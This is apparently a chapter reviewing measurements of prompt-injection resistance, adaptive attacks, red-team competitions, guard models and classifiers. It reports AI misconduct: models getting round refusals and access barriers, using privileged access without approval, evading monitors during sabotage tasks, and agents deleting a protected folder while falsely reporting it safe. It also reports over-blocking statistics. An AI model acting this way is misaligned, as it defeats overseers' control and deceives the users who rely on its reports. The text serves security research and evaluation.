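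### Developers' own figures on prompt injection

The results of developers' pre-release tests on their newest models are much better than those for GPT-5-Mini. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also resisted 99.99% of users' direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that such percentages measure attack attempts across OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

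OpenAI generates these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so the tests may resemble what the model trained on. Gray Swan, an outside security company, supplied a different set of 1,810 attacks. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic reported lower rates for Claude Opus 5 in July. According to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success in one attempt and 2.0% within 15. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two tests evidently differed, and the 2.0% for Opus 5 is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%.

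Resistance to attack can depend more on the setting than on the model. In Anthropic's February figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 24 attempts would have given a 99% chance of a breach. The lower rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts suggests that some test cases were very resistant while others broke quickly. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every conflicting instruction from a tool result in all five runs, so a perfect score on a fixed set of scenarios was compatible with frequent failure in a different setting.

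These figures don't always isolate the effect of training. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, with reasoning on, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without the additional safeguards Anthropic runs in its product and 0.5% of the time with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the later Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. But Opus 4.8 had also reached 0% across 129 scenarios with safeguards on and reasoning off, so a 0% rate in these tests doesn't show that training alone would be enough.

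### Tests of staying within limits

Resisting a stranger's instruction is different from respecting a limit that gets in the way of the task. OpenAI tested the second ability without its outside safeguards, which makes the results more informative about training:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model's refusal of a command | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a barrier such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
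| Attacked off-limits test equipment during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have learned their specific answers. The gap between 0% and 19% may be due to how clearly each test states the limit. When the second model refuses a command, its message includes an instruction not to try anything similar, which the agent would have to infer from an access error.

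OpenAI warns that the lack of failures in these tests doesn't prove Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. One reason is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

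### Trained and prompted policies compared

The Astra card also compares training and prompting fairly directly. OpenAI gave agents office tasks that had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions but could always be completed safely. It ran the tasks with and without a *confirmation policy*, a list in the prompt of actions that need the user's approval. The table gives the share of runs with an unintended harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak.

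| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the policy in the prompt | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy in the prompt | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra failed less often without the written policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it. The policy text more than halved Sol's failures but made little difference to Astra's overall rate, probably because OpenAI had trained Astra both to be careful with such actions and to follow this policy. The text still reduced Astra's failure rate on purchases and other transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. The two models differ in many ways besides this training, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from it. The overall failure rate stayed above zero with either method alone and with both together.

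A prompted policy is far easier to change than a trained one. If the shop raises its limit to $600, someone edits one line and the next conversation uses the new figure. To change a trained policy, whoever controls the weights must retrain the model and check that nothing else has got worse. Until then, the model may still follow the old rule even when the prompt states the new one. Developers therefore train general rules and the habit of obeying deployers, and deployers write the particulars.

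Over-blocking depends heavily on what the training rewards. When Guo and colleagues left out the items that penalise refusals, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in the safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who looked only at robustness would have chosen the worse model. If a prompted rule blocks too much, a deployer can reword it the same day, but if a trained rule does, they have to work around it or wait for the next version.

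Anyone with access to a system prompt can see whether it sets a limit of $500 or $5,000, but a trained policy is spread across billions of weights that people can't read, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour. The written reasoning of a model trained by deliberative alignment gives some help, since it may include the rule the model is applying. However, OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without OpenAI's internal monitors detecting them.

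## Tests against attackers who adapt

Many of the developers' tests use attacks written before the test began. The success rate of these attacks is a poor guide to how well the defence would work against an attacker who can see how it responds and try again. This attacker gets more attempts, and the attempts improve because each failure is a clue about what to change. Researchers call an attack *adaptive* if the attacker adjusts it to the particular defence.

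### Trying again

Suppose the shop's agent wrongly pays a large refund in 1% of attempts. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, that comes to 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
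| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

A defence that is ten times better makes the attacker try about ten times as often.

Real attempts are not fully independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the success rate is 1% because one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 500 times has only a 1% chance of success, far below the 99% in the table. One who tries all hundred wordings is certain to succeed by the hundredth attempt, whereas the formula gives 63%. An attacker who learns from near misses may need even fewer attempts.

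Real models show both patterns. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested agents that could delete files and measured how much the outcomes depended on the wording of the attack. The outcomes for Gemini 2.5 Flash depended almost entirely on wording, so a given wording nearly always worked or nearly always failed. Wording had almost no effect on the outcomes for GPT-5-nano, so it would have made sense for an attacker to repeat a failed attack.

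The rate can also change when the attack stays the same. Under one set of test conditions, GPT-4.1 deleted files in 16 of 74 trials on one of the provider's server configurations and in 1 of 126 on another. A shop usually can't choose the configuration, and if it had tested on the second, it would have badly underestimated its risk on the first.

### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

Many studies of prompt injection use *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, banking, travel bookings and team chat. Each test case combines an ordinary task from the user with an instruction planted by an attacker. For example, the user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to an outsider. The original version had 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and later versions have over 900.

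*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts afterwards to see, for example, whether money moved. AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's task as a normal request to check whether the agent can do it, since an agent that can't transfer money would otherwise look secure.

AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of attacks, and a defence can block nearly all of them and still be weak against attacks that adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two prompt-based defences that let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but over 95% of adaptive ones.

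They gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all, regardless of cost. A shop would also care how much an attack costs, since nobody would spend $10,000 to steal one $800 refund. But an attacker who finds an attack that works can use it on many orders or sell it.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that the best possible result is for a serious attempt to break it to fail. The attack success rate measured in a test is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, so the defence may be weaker than the test suggests. The theorems on adversarial prompts imply, under their assumptions, that a successful prompt exists, and these tests give some idea of how hard it is to find.

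A model that has resisted one kind of attack in many trials can still be vulnerable to another. In Leong's experiments, Anthropic's models deleted nothing in more than 2,400 trials with standard forged instructions, but a differently constructed attack then succeeded against one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 69.3% of trials.

### Firewalls between an agent and its tools

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a defence they call a firewall, which consists of two language models placed between the agent and its tools. The *Minimizer* strips the agent's requests of private information that the tool doesn't need. The *Sanitizer* rewrites each tool result to leave out anything that looks like a planted instruction. The Sanitizer still has to read the untrusted text, whereas some other designs keep such text away from the model that plans the agent's actions.

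On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, with GPT-4o as the agent, the Sanitizer reduced attack success to zero. The table compares it with some alternatives.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% |
| Marking off tool results with special characters | 41.7% | 71.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 85.5% |
| Injection detector | 8.0% | 41.5% |
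| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 74.1% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 0.0% | 58.4% |

The marking method in the second row is *spotlighting*, one of the two prompt-based defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. It let through 41.7% of fixed attacks here, so even results from a fixed list of attacks depend heavily on which list and model the testers chose.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues called the firewall's results on public benchmarks "perfect security" but doubted that the benchmarks were hard enough. So they built a three-stage test on AgentDojo's team-chat tasks, using each stage only when the earlier ones had failed. The first stage used an existing AgentDojo attack, the second used new templates, and in the third a language model that knew the defence revised its attack over ten rounds. The Sanitizer let through 0% of attacks in the first stage, but the total rose to 12.5% after the second and 30.0%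 after the third. PromptArmor, an older defence with a published rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo, let through 75.5% by the end of the test.

So the Sanitizer was the better of the two. But the 30.0% came after only ten rounds of revision, and a patient attacker might take a hundred. The Sanitizer's designers also built the attacker used in the test, and other people might have found weaknesses they missed.

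The team found faults in the benchmarks. Some of AgentDojo's planted instructions replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attack. Fixing these cases and some overly strict scoring raised GPT-4o's completion rate under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the team let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. A fixed test can therefore make a model look much weaker than it is, as well as much stronger.

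A defense can also score well on security while blocking too much legitimate work. The injection detector in the table stopped every attack in a version of τ-bench, the simulated shop and airline, but the agent completed only 6.9% of its ordinary tasks with the detector running, compared with 51.7% without it.

### Agents that use websites

Web agents read pages that strangers wrote. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for two types of agent. A *browser-use agent* receives a picture of the page and a list of its buttons and text fields, while a *computer-use agent* receives only the picture. Both used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

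The researchers made local copies of pages from ten websites and added pop-ups that tried to lead the agent into downloading a file, signing in or granting a permission. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took that final step before any alarm. In the fixed test, they ran every defence on the same 180 pages three times for each type of agent. In the adaptive test, a language model received a description of the defence and revised each page over at most ten rounds, using the defence's responses.

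| Defence | Browser-use: fixed | Browser-use: adaptive | Computer-use: fixed | Computer-use: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B, a detector of malicious pages | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a detector that reads screenshots | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which compares actions with the task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD, which adds worked examples to the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

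Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time across all the defences tested. This average is weak evidence about the effect of adaptation, because undefended agents already failed 89% to 92% of the time and most of the defences had hardly helped against the fixed pages either. The effect is clearer with SnapGuard, which blocked most of the fixed attacks, largely because of incidental visual features of the test pages, but lost most of that advantage once the attacker could revise the pages.

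Several of these defences had reduced attack success to nearly 0% on an older set of pop-ups that openly stated their malicious purpose. They failed on the new fixed pages, before anyone had adapted the attacks. Anyone who relied on the older benchmark would have underestimated the risk even from an attacker who made only one attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, and attack success fell to 0% for both types of agent. This result seems to be for the fixed pages, since the earlier figures it improves on are. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 38.9% to 76.7% of harmless versions of the same pop-ups, up from 1.1%. It may have learned to recognise how these pop-ups look more than whether they are harmful.

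Attackers don't always have to practise on their target. Pages tuned against the Qwen agent also worked on agents built on two other models, with average success rates between 83.9% and 94.7%. This makes account lockouts less effective. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the shop could limit the risk per account to about 5% by locking accounts after five suspicious requests. But an attacker who had practised on a similar agent elsewhere could succeed on the first attempt.

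### Public competitions

Competitions use human attackers, who come up with ideas that an automated attacker may not. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents built on 22 models break their policies in 44 simulated deployments. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 caused a violation. Every model repeatedly broke its policy for every type of behaviour the organisers targeted.

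By those totals, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The organisers' main figure is higher, at 12.7%, because they divided by user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. Direct messages to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 4.2% for direct messages and 36.8% for hidden instructions. This suggests that the shop should be more suspicious of an email attached to a complaint than of the complaint itself.

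The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt broke the policy for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Within ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 89%, so the formula is a reasonable guide here, though it was a poor one for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. The selected attacks had all worked before, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary attacker starting from nothing would succeed.

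A later competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), focused on hidden instructions and set a harder goal. In nearly every scenario, an attack had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

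If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about eight for an even chance of succeeding against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 138 against Claude Opus 4.5. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

The averages also mix experts with beginners. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and an attacker of that skill would do better than the average. But participants also had advantages that real attackers often lack, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. This is a fair warning against reading the rates as real-world frequencies, but a more skilled group could still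 have exceeded them.

### Three scores for the same trials

All these rates depend on what the testers count as a violation. Leong's study, revised in October 2026, shows how much this can matter. The agents managed files and had a tool for deleting them. Their stored memory contained a genuine record with an instruction to preserve a project folder, and a forged record with a claim of authority and a request for a clean-up. Leong wrote 50 versions of the forged record and ran each one ten times on each of 29 models, which left 14,294 trials after he excluded technical errors.

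Before collecting the data, he had decided to count a violation when the agent's delete request named the protected folder. But most of the agents that deleted something named the larger folder that contained it. On a real computer this would normally destroy the protected folder too, yet his rule scored it as leaving the folder alone. He then applied two broader rules to the same records:

| What counts as a violation | Average rate across models | Models above 5% |
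|---|---|---|
| A delete request that names the protected folder | 1.21% | 4 of 29 |
| A delete request that covers the protected folder | 12.9% | 13 of 29 |
| Any delete request | 20.2% | 16 of 29 |

The first rule misses obvious damage, just as a shop that counted only single refunds above $500 would miss larger refunds split into smaller ones. The third counts deletions elsewhere that the record didn't prohibit. The second is closest to what the record was meant to protect, but Leong chose it after seeing the data, which calls for some caution. It also measures requests rather than damage, because the deletion tool was simulated.

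The agents' own accounts would not have exposed the problem. Two models read what the agents wrote in 1,647 of the trials where the request named the larger folder. In 62.1% of those trials, the agent reported a deletion and stated or implied that the protected folder was safe.

The wording of the forged record mattered as much as the scoring. One fixed version led vulnerable models to delete in 40% to 100% of trials. It named the protected folder and none of the 50 varied versions named any folder, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of varying the wording. The system prompt in these tests did not forbid deletion. In a smaller experiment, Leong used the fixed attack on OpenAI's o4-mini to compare that prompt with one that forbade deletion. The model deleted in 96% of trials with the original prompt and still did so in 40.5% with the explicit rule. The rule apparently helped a good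 deal, although the user's request changed along with the prompt.

The study needs more caution than most. Leong is its only author, and no one else has replicated the results. In the first version, he presented the 1.21% on its own and claimed that a model had recognised forged instructions and obeyed them anyway. He has withdrawn that claim because his keyword search had mostly matched output stating that nothing looked forged. He also withdrew statements that he had notified the vendors and released his code and data. The revised version comes with neither code nor data, so outsiders cannot check the counts. The lesson about scoring depends less on the exact numbers, since deleting a folder clearly deletes its contents.

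Leong also tested a reference monitor outside the model, in 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The monitor let a stored record into the context only if it carried a valid, recent cryptographic signature. It allowed a deletion only if the software had issued a permit for that part of the disk. In 750 trials the record was forged, altered, expired or unsigned, and the monitor rejected every one before the model saw it. In the other 600, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted area. Every attempt failed, and no file outside a permit's scope was deleted in any of the 1,350 trials.

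These zeros are a different kind of evidence from a low attack success rate, because the monitor applies the same rule every time. A thousand repetitions mainly confirm that the programmer wrote the rule correctly. Leong calls the experiment a test of correct functioning and makes no claim about how the monitor would fare against adaptive attackers. The test was still worth running, since a simpler version of the check would have approved 34 of the 83 attempts.

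The monitor did not stop malicious requests that came in a validly signed record when a permit already covered the target. In 31 of 42 such trials, the models deleted files inside the permitted area, and the monitor allowed it, as its rule required. This is the confused-deputy problem, which a signature and a permit do not solve. A limit on output length had cut off some of Claude's requests. When Leong raised that limit, successful legitimate deletions rose from 120 to 144 of 150, and malicious deletions inside the permitted area rose from 31 to 36 of 42.

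## Experiments with a second model that checks the first

A fixed check on a refund call can't determine whether the customer agreed to a refund instead of a replacement, because her answer is only in the conversation. A *guard model*, which is a second language model, can at least look for that answer. It reads a policy written in ordinary language, along with an action or response that the first model proposes, and decides whether to allow it.

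In the shop, the software would hold each refund call until the guard had read the refund policy, the call and some of the conversation, and approved the refund. A manager could edit the policy without asking anyone to translate it into code.

Because the guard has its own context, it avoids two of the agent's problems. First, the agent is instructed to resolve the complaint, and the guard isn't. In ScopeBench, agents often broke explicit limits when obeying them meant failing the task. Second, the agent may be forty messages into an argument with the customer, while the guard can start each call with little in its context besides the policy.

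But the guard still reads text that an attacker may have influenced. The customer's messages affect the amount and the stated reason in the refund call, and if the guard also reads the conversation, an attacker can write messages to manipulate the guard as well as the agent. Ordinary software can enforce the guard's verdicts, but like the gate that Ray describes, it then enforces the mistaken ones too.

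### A guard trained on tool calls

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's AWS AI Labs compared guards with an agent that has the policy in its own prompt. They built a dataset, PolicyGym, from simulated applications whose databases can be reset after each test. The policies come from ten templates, including limits on amounts, limits on backdating, and rules that users may touch only their own records. Every violation uses a tool that the policy permits, so a guard can't succeed by memorising a list of forbidden tools. A typical violation would be an $800 refund made through the shop's ordinary refund tool.

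Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the test requests, each meant to lead to either a violation or a harmless action. Claude Sonnet 5 responded with tool calls without access to the policy, and the software ran them. Code then checked each call against the rule, Sonnet 5 proposed a label, and a person reviewed it. The team kept only cases that the code could decide and the reviewer approved. The main test has 1,070 episodes, half of them with violations, from applications that supplied no training data.

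The guard is Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. In each of ten training rounds, an attacker model wrote new requests, the guard judged the resulting calls, and the team trained the guard on a balanced set of violations and compliant calls, including some it had misjudged. The guard received the request, which was the only input the attacker controlled, along with the proposed call, the policy, the tool's description and any state visible before the call.

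| System | Episodes where a violating call ran | Harmless episodes refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 as agent, no policy | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as agent, policy in prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Trained Qwen3-14B as guard | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Untrained Qwen3-14B as guard | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Clef-Flash as guard | 13.5% | 12.1% |
| Phi-4 as guard | 15.0% | 28.4% |
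| GPT-6-luna as guard | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, an earlier specialised guard | 32.5% | 2.8% |

The 98.5% mostly reflects how the team built the test, since the violating episodes are ones in which an agent without the policy had already proposed a violating call. The figure is a baseline for the other rows, not an estimate of how often agents misbehave.

The trained guard let through the fewest violations. Compared with Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't trained for the task, it caught 12 more of the 535 violations but also blocked 12 more of the 535 harmless episodes. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a missed violation harms the shop compared with an annoyed customer. On a smaller test with less familiar applications, the trained guard did better than Haiku on both measures, missing 7.9% of violations and blocking 5.9% of harmless episodes.

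Much of the effect of training came from moving the threshold for blocking. The guard can give five responses, from "pass" through "verify" to "block", and in the table only "block" stops a call. The untrained guard often marked violations "verify" instead of blocking them. Shang and colleagues rescored the same outputs, counting every "verify" as a block. The untrained guard then missed 3.2% of violations and the trained guard 3.0%, a difference of one episode. Over-blocking was 14.6% for the untrained guard and 12.5% for the trained one. A shop willing to send more customers to a manager could therefore have had most of the security without the training.

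### Why the two rates cannot be multiplied

A shop could put the policy in the agent's prompt and also add the guard. If the agent lets through 14.8% of violations and the guard 8.2%, multiplying the rates suggests that only 1.2% would get past both. Shang and colleagues did not test this combination, and their figures don't support the calculation. The correct formula is:

P(both fail) = P(agent fails) × P(guard misses, given that the agent failed)

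The last factor is the guard's miss rate on violations that an agent proposes after reading the policy. The 8.2% figure was measured on calls by an agent that had never seen the policy, and many of those violations were presumably obvious. An agent that has the policy declines most of the obvious ones, so the violations it still proposes may be those that a guard is also likely to miss.

Out of 535 violating episodes, the agent with the policy failed in 79 and the guard missed 44. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, six or seven episodes would appear in both groups, which gives the combined rate of 1.2%. If all 44 of the guard's misses were among the agent's 79 failures, the combined rate would be 8.2%, and adding the policy to the agent's prompt would not have improved on the guard alone. Both rates assume that the guard would judge the informed agent's calls as it judged the others.

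The combined rate of over-blocking is uncertain for the same reason. The agent refused 8.8% of harmless requests and the guard blocked 7.5%, so together they would reject between 8.8% and 16.3%, depending on how many of the same requests both reject.

### Harder conditions for the guard

Nobody revised the PolicyGym requests after seeing how the finished guard responded, so by the reasoning of Nasr and colleagues, the 8.2% is a lower bound on an adaptive attacker's success rate. The trained guard was also less selective outside the applications it was trained on. In a pilot with 180 cases and simulated tool responses, training cut missed violations from 20.0% to 2.2% but raised the share of harmless calls blocked from 34.4% to 47.8%.

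A false alarm becomes more likely as a task involves more calls, just as an attacker becomes more likely to succeed with more attempts. If a guard has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless call, the chance of at least one false alarm in 15 calls is 54%. Shang and colleagues saw a similar result on an outside benchmark where records averaged about 15 calls. The trained guard flagged 12 of the 18 harmless records, though this is a small sample.

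A guard can also fail to give a usable answer. In this study, the software let a call through when it couldn't parse the guard's response. That happened only once on each test with Claude Haiku 4.5, but a shop that adopted the same default would give attackers a reason to look for inputs that make the guard's output unreadable.

The biggest limitation is that Shang and colleagues discarded every test case that ordinary code couldn't decide. They didn't compare the guard with such code, and they accept that a deployer with complete executable checks can use them directly. They trained a guard because many companies have only a written policy. For a plain $500 limit, though, PolicyGym gives no reason to prefer a guard model that misses 8% of violations.

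### A checker that reads the whole conversation

Guards are more useful for rules about what people said. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), which describes a different system from the PolicyGuard-4B in the table, counts 43 separate requirements in the airline policy from the second version of τ-bench. Of these, 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. For example, the agent must list the details of a booking and get the customer's explicit agreement before making it.

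A guard that sees only the booking call can't check such a rule, and Kang and colleagues calculate what that costs. Let p be the probability that a call complies, given the call and the conversation before it. If a guard must estimate this probability from the call alone, its smallest possible average squared error is:

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | call)]

The first term is the error that remains even with the full conversation, and the second is the penalty for not seeing it. Suppose 80% of identical booking calls follow a confirmation and the rest don't. Both terms are zero for a guard that reads the conversation accurately. For a guard given only the call, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its best policy is to approve every call, which is wrong 20% of the time however capable the guard is.

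PolicyGuard therefore gives its checker the whole conversation. Before each call that would change a booking or issue compensation, the checker also receives the airline's policy and a checklist for the tool being called, which a language model generated from the policy. It checks the call against the requirements and either allows or blocks it. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent a short message about what is missing, so the agent can ask the customer and try again. The checker skips calls that only look up information.

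Kang and colleagues tested three agents on 50 airline tasks, each time using the same model as agent and checker. The agent should refuse the customer's request in 24 tasks and carry out a change in the other 26. A task counts as passed only if the agent succeeds in all four attempts.

| Model | All tasks | Tasks that require refusal | Tasks that require action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% → 58% | 75% → 100% | 19% → 19% |
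| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 96% → 100% | 50% → 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 75% → 100% | 23% → 23% |

The gain on refusals is large and statistically significant across the three models together, but the change on tasks that require action is not. Even with perfect scores on 24 tasks, the true share of tasks with a failure could be as high as about 12% if the tasks were a random sample. The checker hardly helped in two other settings, where GPT 5.4 completed one more of 114 retail tasks and one more of 114 telecom tasks. The airline result may therefore be due in large part to that airline's unusually procedural rules.

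In a version without the checklist, the agent succeeded in 26% of single attempts at tasks that required action. When the dialogue between the customer and the agent was removed from the checker's input, the agent succeeded in none of 104 attempts. The checker could not confirm the customer's consent, so it blocked legitimate changes along with illegitimate ones.

The checker can also block actions it should allow. It once blocked a change because the customer had confirmed in a full sentence instead of with the single word "yes". The generated checklist also contained errors. It captured 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, and it gave a free baggage allowance of three bags where the policy allows four. The checker's prompt also included the original policy, which limited the effect of these errors but didn't guarantee that the checker would follow the policy over the checklist.

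The checker added only about one cent to each conversation, which raised total costs by 21% for GPT 5.4 and 7% for the other two models. The delay was more noticeable, with average time per task rising from 32 to 45 seconds for GPT 5.4 and from 68 to 112 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using a smaller model as the checker for GPT 5.4 removed nearly all of the delay, but the score on all tasks fell from 58% to 52%.

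### Guards for chat answers

Developers also use guards to decide what a chat assistant may discuss. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model in two sizes, reasons in writing about whatever policy a company gives it, then labels a piece of content. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a hard test in which the model applied several policies at once and scored a point only if it was right about all of them. The larger version was right on 46.3% of items and the smaller on 43.6%. The ordinary gpt-oss models it was built from scored about 32%, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%. On two public sets of content with simpler labels, the guard's F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms, was between 79% and 83%.

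Some of the errors probably come from misunderstanding the policy. *GSPR* (2025), which introduced another guard that reasons about written policies, examined 80 of that guard's wrong verdicts. The guard had misread the policy in 20 of them and had been too restrictive in 17.

A guard model that reads a written policy can apply a new rule as soon as someone writes it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, this approach suits developers who lack enough examples to train a dedicated classifier and can tolerate some delay. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, according to the technical report. The reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, so OpenAI runs smaller classifiers first to choose what its internal version should examine. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*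 reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

Training as a guard doesn't necessarily make a model harder to manipulate. OpenAI tested whether users could get its two guards, and the models they came from, to output a phrase that a developer's message had prohibited. The larger guard resisted in 78.9% of tests, compared with 90.9% for its original model, and the smaller guard resisted in 43.9%, compared with 66.1%. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, which is not the guards' intended use, so they don't measure how often an attacker could change a verdict. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), a paper from outside OpenAI, tested the smaller guard as a classifier and found it more robust to jailbreaks than Llama Guard, an older guard with a fixed list of hazards, but less robust than the paper's own method.

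### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic also starts from a written policy but uses it to train a classifier in advance. People write a *constitution*, a list of what is and isn't allowed. For example, it allows help with college chemistry but not with chemical weapons. Language models generate examples from the constitution, and Anthropic trains classifiers on them. The classifier is fast, but changing the policy means generating new examples and training again.

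According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased compute use by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations.

That version used separate classifiers for the user's messages and the model's answers. Some answers look harmful only when read with the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both sides. It then reduced the compute required by adding a lightweight first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive second stage.

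In the final design, the first stage is a *linear probe*, which multiplies the numbers in the protected model's hidden states by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness. The model has already computed those numbers, so the probe adds little computation. In the paper's example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The theorem of Ball and colleagues covers fast, independent filters, so it doesn't apply to the probe, which relies on the model's own computation. About 5.5% of exchanges go to the second stage, where the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times a separate classifier's score.

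Paid testers tried to extract answers to eight prohibited questions. In the table, a serious attack is one that extracted answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious attacks found | Cost (older system = 100) | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both sides | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
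| Two stages, both separate models | 5 in 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

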